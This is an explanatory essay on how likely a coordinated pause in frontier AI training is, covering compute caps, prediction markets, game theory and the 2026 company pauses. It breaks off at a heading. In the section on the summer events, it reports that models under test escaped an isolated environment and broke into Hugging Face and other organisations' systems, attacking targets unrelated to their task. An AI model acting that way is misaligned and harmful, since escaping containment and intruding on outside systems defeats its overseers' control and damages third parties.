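# How likely is a coordinated pause in frontier AI training, and how labour, biosecurity and national-security coalitions change the odds

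## What would count as a coordinated pause

A coordinated pause in frontier AI training binds several rival developers at once to halt or cap their training of the most capable AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Only a handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and Chinese developers are not far behind. Some people who want a pause fear that developers will lose control of their systems, others fear that criminals or states will misuse them, and others worry mainly about jobs.

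Supporters of a pause also want to stop different things. In 2026 "pause" could mean a delay of a few weeks at one company or a ten-year ban built into the design of computer chips, so an estimate of how likely a pause is means little unless it is clear which kind is meant. The proposals can be sorted by what they limit, whom they bind, how long they last, and who enforces them.

### Training, inference and the training cap

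Developers build a frontier model in two broad stages. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and other data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and argues that other methods mostly make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer users' questions. A pause on training would not affect inference, so people could keep using existing models.

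The most literal way to limit training is a training cap, an upper limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train one model. Its attraction is that a developer can work out the size of a run before starting it, whereas nobody knows quite what a model will be able to do until it exists. The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication, and for pretraining there is a rule of thumb:

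training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many, which adds four.

By this rule, training a model with 10^12 parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Under a cap of 10^26, this run would be illegal, and the developer would have to shrink the model or stop after about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens. Inference needs only the first two of the six operations, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10^15. The training run uses as many operations as about 90 billion such answers.

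The cap limits operations, but most supporters of a pause worry about capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. If better methods let developers reach the same capability with a third of the computing each year, a model that needed 1.8 × 10^26 operations would need about 6 × 10^25 a year later, well under the cap. A fixed cap therefore limits the gains from larger runs but doesn't prevent those from better methods. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap every year at the rate methods improve. At a threefold improvement each year, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years.

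The threefold rate of efficiency gains assumed here is shaky, because nobody observes the rate directly. Researchers infer it by comparing how much computing older and newer models needed to reach the same score, and the result depends on which test they pick and on whether a method that helps in large runs also helps in small ones. The rate may also be changing. WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited much of this to help from AI itself. That estimate covers progress from all causes, so it doesn't yield an efficiency rate, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As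 Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who thinks efficiency gains make up a very large part of the speed-up. A pause could slow efficiency gains, since researchers need computing power to try out new methods.

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the model in the example falls under the cap after ln(1.8) / ln(r) years. That is a little over six months if efficiency triples each year, ten months if it doubles, and seventeen months if it grows by a factor of 1.5. The uncertainty about r matters far more for a pause meant to last a decade than it does in this example.

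The rule also covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts, most of which the developer discards, and every token uses operations too. A cap that excluded these operations would encourage developers to shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

### Other things to limit

A capability threshold avoids the drift by limiting ability itself. Once a model's measured ability passes a set level, further training or release requires added safeguards or permission. According to WPXI, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would block models at certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) refers to limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But evaluators can test a model only once it at least partly exists, so a threshold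 works best as a rule about when to stop a run already under way, or about what the developer may do next.

Pachocki's proposal might ease this. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that in fact came next, then

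perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Developers can track perplexity throughout pretraining, and it falls with better methods as well as bigger runs. To compare models fairly, however, two developers would have to use the same test text, and a figure taken after pretraining misses whatever reinforcement learning adds later. That omission is tolerable if Pachocki is right that the later methods mostly draw out what is already there. If he is wrong, developers could get around a perplexity limit through reinforcement learning, just as they could with a cap that counted only pretraining.

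Some proposals target the use of AI to build AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, and in its full form they do so without human involvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 that would ban recursive self-improvement, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Such a ban would restrict how developers make progress, but they could still train models of any size by other means.

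Other proposals would restrict hardware. *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a bill that would temporarily ban building data centres. Such a moratorium limits computing power indirectly, because developers could still train on every chip already installed. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a stricter plan, which they call a hardwired pause. As two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained to Nautilus, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict certain operations that training needs. These chips could also be designed to block any model that had not passed a safety standard. Meanwhile, governments would register existing training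 chips and check how their owners used them.

### Who is bound, for how long, and by whom

The length of a pause affects who has to take part and how it is enforced. The hardwired pause would last about ten years, and it assumes that the United States and China would each stop if they could confirm that the other had stopped. The few governments with control over the chip supply chain would enforce it. A single Dutch company in that chain makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips. A shorter pause might not need all of this. Holliday thinks that the United States could stop alone for a while, and that this might get China interested.

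Some proposals set the length of a pause by naming a date or a number of months. Others would end it when a condition is met, and these are harder to judge because that may happen quickly or never. The Sanders–Casar bill would hold back the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), so the pause would be long if the department were slow. Anthropic's own delay has both a six-week minimum and a condition that extends it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January 2027.

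Five kinds of arrangement, from weakest to strongest, cover most of what people have proposed.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Coordinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's delay | That company, for as long as it chooses | Nobody outside the company | No |
| Matched voluntary delays | The companies that join | The companies themselves, perhaps with outside evaluators | Only if they commit to common terms |
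| A US law | Every frontier developer under US jurisdiction | A federal agency and the courts | Yes |
| A US–China agreement | Developers in both countries | Each government at home, with checks on the other | Yes |
| A wider treaty | Developers in all the member states | Member governments, perhaps with an international body | Yes |

The second row needs the most care. If two companies happen to postpone training in the same month, each for its own reasons, the pause isn't coordinated, because either can restart without breaking a commitment. If they agree not to begin a certain kind of run until a set date, or until outside evaluators have approved both, the pause is coordinated even though no law requires it. Such a pause may be fragile, but it still counts. A US law also counts, although Chinese developers would remain free to train, because it binds several rivals at once. A definition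 that requires China's participation covers only the last two rows, and a pause in that sense is less likely.

The rows are ordered by how many developers an arrangement binds and how hard it is to leave, not by how strict its limit is. To count as a coordinated pause, a measure must bind rivals and also prevent or reduce at least one training run that would otherwise go ahead. A firm agreement among four American companies to start no new pretraining for six months would prevent a good deal of training, but a treaty that capped training at a level no company planned to reach would prevent none.

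That condition rules out several policies that newspapers report alongside pauses. Audits and pre-release testing (by government or licensed outside testers) let training continue unless a failed test stops it. A data-centre moratorium or a ban on AI building AI doesn't count on its own, although either could be part of a pause.

Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, is hard to classify. Its best-known advocate distinguishes it from a pause. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in Part 2 he also calls for legal speed limits, and a rule that forbids further training past a threshold until safeguards catch up halts that training while they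 lag. Such a rule would count as a coordinated pause, whatever its sponsors called it, if it applied to several rivals and actually stopped a run, but not if every developer cleared each threshold on schedule.

### From an open letter to a practical question

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No coordinated pause followed. The letter was clear about who should pause and for how long, but less precise about the limit, since "more powerful than GPT-4" gives neither a number of training operations nor a test score.

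Amodei now says that a six-month pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little to study. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Current models show in detail what goes wrong, which gives safety researchers something to work on. He thinks that even a year or two of delay before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is a good one for laboratory safety work, but it applies less to political work. Governments could have spent six months in 2023 working on ways to check how much computing power a rival was using, and they did not need stronger models for that.

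Three years later those tools were still missing, and this was the main complaint of the next large appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capability could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nobody can enforce the last two rows of the table without such tools, but the signatories did not ask for a pause or name a cap or a date.

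The statement's signatories include Pachocki, Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao. The open letter of 2023 came largely from people who were asking the laboratories to stop, whereas here the scientific leaders of several laboratories were asking for the means to slow down together. A signature is evidence of support for having that option, but weaker evidence of support for using it, and the signatories' own comments vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a milder reason, that the statement helps establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination, and he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.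 Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

Events that summer made the matter more pressing. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during evaluations, and that Meta acknowledged one of its own. According to Amodei, the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he was alarmed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and he feared that a more capable group with the same disposition could do catastrophic harm within six to twelve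 months. That is one executive's forecast, but the companies involved reported the incidents against their own interest.

### The outages of November 2026

The evidence is much thinner for the events that frightened the public most. Around 11 November 2026, a failure at Microsoft cut off email and other office services worldwide. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) communications network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had problems on 16 November, as did Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency the next day, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Many people suspected AI-driven attacks, and some in the United States and Britain bought up generators and emergency supplies.

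Nobody has shown that AI caused any of these failures. *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives fairly detailed explanations for the two largest. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect that had been in its network gateway servers, unnoticed, since July. A routine transfer of traffic exposed the defect while about 14 per cent of server capacity was already out of service, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers stopped responding. The FAA found that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed old telecommunications equipment. Its investigators were looking at two sites, including a radio station in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause, and the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything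 AI-related".

Both accounts were preliminary, and they came from organisations with a reason to prefer mundane explanations. Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that a common agent behind all the failures seemed very unlikely, but that he could not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence statistically improbable. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because the cluster partly reflects media attention. Once a Microsoft outage and a national grounding have filled the news, reporters notice a fault in Apple's music service that they would have ignored in another week.

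A more modest claim, with better support, is that AI models now find software flaws faster than companies can safely repair them, so companies rush out patches that break things. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI appeared to be contributing to the outages in this way. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a bdnews24 summary of Guardian reporting, attributes a similar view to experts. The claim is plausible as a general account of the pressure on engineers, but it remains unproven as an explanation of these outages. Neither Microsoft's defect nor the FAA's router has a known connection to a flaw discovered by an AI model. Even if Warner is right, a pause on training would not have prevented the outages, because the models that find the flaws are already in use.

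## What forecasters have said, and what their numbers measure

No published forecast matches the definition of a coordinated pause given above, and none from autumn 2026 appears to give a probability for one. The available figures are for related events, such as one company announcing a pause or Congress passing some kind of AI law. Most of them predate the Hugging Face incident.

The forecasts come from two kinds of site. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and the site combines them into a community prediction. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi run prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 13 cents, the implied probability is about 13 per cent. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold has mostly used play money. Each question has resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer is Yes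 or No, and these often matter more than the question's headline.

### A pause by one company

The longest record comes from Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), which asked whether any of the three would announce, before 1 January 2026, a pause of all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A copy of the page from 13 January 2025 shows a median of 4 per cent from 81 forecasters. The mean was 6.7 per cent, so some forecasts must have been well above the rest. By June 2025 the community prediction was 2.5 per cent, from 85 forecasters, with a range of 1 to 5 per cent.

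A Manifold market, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, copied the question and its criteria. One company was enough, and the length of the pause did not matter, so a one-day halt at Anthropic alone would have counted. The forecast therefore did not measure the chance of coordination, but it does give a rough upper limit for one form of it. If the three companies had agreed to pause together for safety reasons, at least one would presumably have announced it, so forecasters who gave any such announcement a 2.5 per cent chance should have given an agreed pause no more than that. A pause required by law might not have counted, since a company could obey without citing safety.

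Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) came closer to measuring coordination. It covered whether the companies would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. In June 2025 its 58 forecasters gave that a 10 per cent chance, with a range of 5 to 17.2 per cent. This was four times the figure for one company acting alone, but companies can promise to constrain capabilities without stopping any training run, which is easier than pausing. By November 2025 the forecast for a joint commitment had fallen to 0.5 per cent, from 59 forecasters, and the question later resolved No.

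Older questions turned out the same way. Two Metaculus users, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), asked whether companies would pause any of their models by the end of 2024 after detecting dangerous capabilities. The questions resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*, a market on limits to large training runs before 2025, drew 80 traders and also resolved No. At a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter, participants put the chance of restrictions on computing capacity by 2027 at 15 per cent. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the workshop is now mainly of historical interest.

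### An enforced international moratorium

Manifold's market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has a much stricter condition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The deadline is 1 January 2034. On 25 March 2026 the price was 23 per cent, with nine traders.

A Yes requires a binding halt to frontier training beyond some threshold, or strict limits meant to prevent AGI, along with real enforcement such as chip controls or inspections. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all adopt these measures, or a smaller group must adopt them and commit to enforcing them on everyone else through sanctions or similar pressure and credible threats to escalate.

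Under these rules, a US law would not count unless Washington also undertook to stop other countries. A pact between the United States and China that left out Europe and threatened nobody would not count either, even though it would bind most of the developers that matter. Because the market covers only the most demanding arrangements, a coordinated pause in the broader sense should be more likely than this moratorium over the same years. The broader chance may still not be above 23 per cent, because that figure may itself be too high. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov lists this market among those he created and notes that many of them are illiquid, which means that little money is on either side and one trade can move the price a long way.

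Other Manifold prices are lower or measure something else. A February 2025 copy of the company-pause market lists related markets at 5 per cent for an international pause on large training runs being in effect on 1 January 2028, and 16 per cent for a voluntary capabilities pause by OpenAI before 2027. In *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, traders gave 15 per cent to an effective international moratorium being the main reason, assuming humanity survives. The question is also based on the premise that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default, so someone who rejects that premise can't use the 15 per cent as a forecast of a moratorium.

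### From several years to one

To compare forecasts with different deadlines, it helps to turn each into a yearly probability. Suppose the chance of a moratorium is q in every year that begins without one. The chance of getting through T years with no moratorium is then (1 − q)^T, which must equal 1 − P, where P is the probability for the whole period. So

q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For 23 per cent over about eight years, q = 1 − 0.77^(1/8), or about 3.2 per cent a year. Dividing 23 by eight gives 2.9 per cent, which is slightly too low because each year's probability applies only if no moratorium has begun in an earlier year. The market for 1 January 2028 implies about 1.8 per cent a year, but the comparison is rough because a pause that began and ended before that date would not count.

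The Metaculus forecasts on a pause by one company look different under the same formula. They include one from October 2024 and one from November 2025.

| Date of reading | Forecasters | Probability before 2026 | Time left | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 82 | 5% | about 14 months | about 4% |
| 13 January 2025 | 81 | 4% | just under 12 months | about 4% |
| June 2025 | 85 | 2.5% | about 6½ months | about 4.5% |
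| November 2025 | 133 | 0.1% | about 6 weeks | about 1% |

The probability halved between October 2024 and June 2025 because the deadline was getting closer, while the yearly rate hardly changed. Only the last reading shows a drop in the yearly rate, and by then forecasters could probably see that no company was about to stop training.

The conversion's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate. If the rate is instead three times as high in the first four years as in the last four, the same 23 per cent gives about 4.8 per cent a year at first and 1.6 per cent later. If the low years come first, the chance of a moratorium within two years is about 3 per cent, against 6 per cent at a constant rate. Readers can't tell from the market price alone which pattern traders had in mind.

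A long deadline also weakens the incentive to correct a bad price. If a real-money market is at 23 per cent, a trader who thinks the true chance is 10 per cent can buy No for 77 cents and expect 90 cents back on average, a gain of about 17 per cent. But she has to wait nearly eight years for it, so she earns about 2 per cent a year and can probably do better elsewhere. An error of 13 points could therefore last for years even if well-informed people noticed it.

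### Would the pauses of 2026 have counted?

Anthropic announced a delay in November 2026, too late to count for the Metaculus question, but the delay can still be compared with the question's criteria. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January for safety and security reasons. Six weeks would have been long enough, since the criteria set no minimum length. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision, but the criteria didn't require one. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller research and development continued, which would also have been allowed because the question covered only runs above a certain size.

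The answer would probably have been No, because a Yes required a pause on "all training runs above a certain size", and Amodei delayed one model without naming a size. Someone could defend a Yes if Anthropic had planned no other run that large, because the delay would then have had the same effect as a pause on everything above that size. But the company did not promise to hold back other large runs, such as reinforcement learning on a model it already had. Amodei also rejected pauses in the essay that announced the delay, which counts against a Yes.

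OpenAI's decision two months earlier is a better fit. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, a class of models rather than a single one. The most capable models are usually also the largest, so a Yes seems likely. Forecasters had once given the event a 4 per cent chance of happening within a year, and it may have happened nine months after their deadline.

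A looser contract, Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, was still open when OpenAI and Anthropic acted. It pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused development or training on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a page where users of a cryptocurrency wallet can trade the contract, showed 13 per cent on 8 June 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. On a plain reading, both OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay satisfy the contract's terms.

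The traders' price in June may still have been reasonable, since events priced at 13 per cent should happen about one time in eight. But the price could reveal little about frontier training, because the contract would have paid the same for a halted side project as for a halt to every large run in the company. Neither pause was coordinated, so even a price of 100 per cent on this contract would leave the chance of a coordinated pause almost as uncertain.

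### Prices on US legislation

Four questions from 2026 concern rules in the United States, and all run to the end of that year. They are Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a Polymarket market on data-centre moratoriums, a Kalshi market that appears in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

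| Question | Enough for a Yes | Probability and date | Traded sum or forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety bill (Polymarket) | A federal law with any one of several provisions, including limits on training | 28% in mid-May; 9% on 3 June | about $99,000 |
| AI regulation (Kalshi, via Solflare) | A federal law of any of several kinds, including some export bans | 32% in March | not given |
| Statute or executive order (Metaculus) | Either one, if it concerns AI safety | 21% in July | 820 forecasters |
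| Data-centre moratorium (Polymarket) | A law suspending approvals anywhere in the United States | 92% in May | about $50,000 |

The 92 per cent is the most misleading figure in the table for anyone interested in a pause, because a single state could produce a Yes while developers carried on training in the other 49. The safety-bill market has a similar but smaller problem, since a law that banned the release of one kind of AI system would qualify even if it didn't restrict training. If the 9 per cent is right, the chance of a federal training cap in 2026 must be well below that. Metaculus's higher figure for July may be partly because its question includes executive orders, which a president can sign without Congress.

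Some of these price movements involved very little money. Polymarket showed $98,173 of total trading on the safety bill in mid-May, and ClearMarket, a site that reproduces market rules and prices, showed about $99,000 on 3 June. Roughly a thousand dollars therefore changed hands while the price fell from 28 to 9 per cent. Orrery's *The market moved*, an automated notice from May, recorded a one-day fall of seven points, to 23 cents, and listed a volume of $151.51. By contrast, traders had put $6 million through Polymarket's contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock-market listing by 28 October, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. A thin market can still be right if the person trading the thousand dollars knows something, but few others have had a reason to check the price.

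The Manifold copy of the Metaculus question had the same weakness. Snapshots from the first half of 2025 show it at 12 per cent with 57 traders and at 4 per cent with 59, under identical criteria. In a general note on accuracy attached to *Will the United States ban AI research by the end of 2037?*, Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. An error of that size is as large as the 4 per cent estimate for a pause, though it would matter little for an event near 50 per cent.

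Every price in the table also predates the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The result has limited relevance to these four markets because the new Congress sits only from January, after their deadlines, and Republican senators had blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. A law could therefore have a low market price in December for passage "before 2027" and still have a much better chance in 2027.

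### Experts on a US–China agreement

Experts have judged the prospects of an agreement between the United States and China, but there is no comparable number. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms-control negotiators and concluded that the two countries will not sign an AI treaty if things continue as they are. Jeremie Harris tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it.

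He does expect the two presidents to negotiate directly after an AI incident with a large death toll. His example is a month-long power cut that kills two million people. If he is right, the yearly chance of an agreement stays very low until such a disaster and then jumps, so a constant yearly rate would describe it poorly. Even then, he sees a practical obstacle, since neither government could yet confirm that the other had stopped.

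## Why rival companies and countries find it hard to slow down together

Harris thinks neither government could confirm that the other had stopped, and companies face the same obstacle. A developer that would gladly slow down with its rivals may keep going because it doubts they would slow down too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, separates two versions of the problem. In one, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, while in the other, it would rather slow down if its rival did but can't count on that. It matters which version describes AI because the remedies differ.

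### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose between slowing and racing without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for them in arbitrary units, with A's number first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, and a higher score means a better outcome for that rival. If B slows down, A gets 4 by slowing down and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to slow down would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

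Now suppose racing can cause an accident that hurts both developers, whoever is responsible. Let c be each developer's expected loss from the accident (its probability times the damage). Both payoffs then fall by c whenever at least one developer races.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1 − c, 5 − c |
| A races | 5 − c, 1 − c | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If the rival slows, A now gets 5 − c by racing and 4 by slowing, so A does better to slow once c is above 1. If the rival races, A still gets one unit more by racing, since the accident may happen anyway. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are then both stable, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing course alone. This second game is usually called a stag hunt, or an assurance game.

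Which outcome the developers reach depends on trust. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will slow. Racing always gains A one unit, while slowing saves A the accident cost c, but only if B slows too. A should therefore slow if

p > 1/c

If c is 2, A has to think B is more likely than not to slow. If c is 1.25, A has to be at least 80 per cent sure. Developers find it easier to cooperate when they fear accidents more, but they will still race if they distrust each other.

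Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping to a limit, can make up for missing trust. Suppose that each side has a probability d of detecting secret racing early enough to start racing itself, so that both end up with 2 − c. A cheat then expects 5 − c − 3d, and keeping the agreement is better whenever c + 3d > 1. Even with no accident cost at all, any chance of detection above one in three is enough to make cheating on an honest partner a bad bet. Detection also limits the damage to a developer whose trust was misplaced, and the condition for slowing becomes

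p > (1 − d) / (c + 2d)

The table gives the confidence in its rival that a developer needs before it should slow.

| Expected accident cost (c) | No detection | Detection half the time | Detection 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never enough | 50% | 6% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 22% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 2% |

If the harm from an accident is set at 2 and there is no way to detect cheating, introducing a method that catches half of all cheating helps cooperation more than doubling the harm does. This is a reason to take seriously the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories' request, which was for tools and not for a pause.

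The game has only two developers. In reality there are more, and slowing removes the danger only if all of them slow. If A has four rivals and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to slow, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 41 per cent, so without detection c would have to be above 2.4. Real developers also interact repeatedly, which should help, because a company that cheats in March can expect its rivals to resume in April. But this works only if a month's lead doesn't decide the race, and people who expect recursive self-improvement fear that it might.

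The assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two also matters. If a second racer adds more than one unit to the expected harm from accidents, slowing becomes the better choice even against a rival who races. A developer that considers itself unusually careful may draw the opposite conclusion. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley imagines a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. Such a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone. Several companies may each believe this about themselves, though they can't all be right.

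Lastly, c includes only the developer's own losses, while most of the damage from a serious accident would fall on other people. If an accident's expected harm to the world were 20 units, the company that caused it might bear only half a unit, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Liability for damage would raise c, as would a regulator's power to shut the company down.

### What the companies did in 2026

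Two companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026, although in the simple game nobody slows while a rival races. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and later referred to the competitive disadvantage of pausing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

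This can be explained by adding to the game a private loss from racing, which a developer avoids by slowing even if its rival races on. The loss could come from lawsuits, stolen models, or the embarrassment of having its own agents break into another company. If the loss is greater than one unit, the developer does better by slowing alone. OpenAI's pause fits this explanation because the company had just had such an accident. But once the company has repaired its security, the private loss falls and the company no longer has this reason to pause, whatever other developers are doing. Pauses of this kind are therefore weak evidence that a company would join its rivals in a long one.

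Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei says no incident caused it. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he writes that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and of security than it then had. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that alongside the delay Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from the main capability teams to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, including some of the most senior capability leads. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, although safety and security teams may use it at once.

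Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. The staff transfers are better evidence of sacrifice, because a company that only wanted to appear to pause would have no reason to move its senior capability researchers. Still, as Parekh notes, Amodei describes all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so a rival who relied on them would be taking a risk.

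The payoff of 1 for a lone slower may also be too pessimistic. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news that investors may have liked. Amodei sees recruitment as a steadier source of reward. He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices decided their choice, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that its example draws others into both races. Recruitment can probably spread a less demanding practice such as outside testing. It is less likely to spread a long halt, because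 ambitious researchers also want to work on the newest models.

Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google product lead Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Releases are weak evidence of training in the same weeks, since a company trains a model well before releasing it. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its restraint conditional on Google's. Google never had an offer to accept or refuse, so nobody learned whether it would have slowed down in return for a firm commitment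 from the other two.

### Amodei's plan for a law

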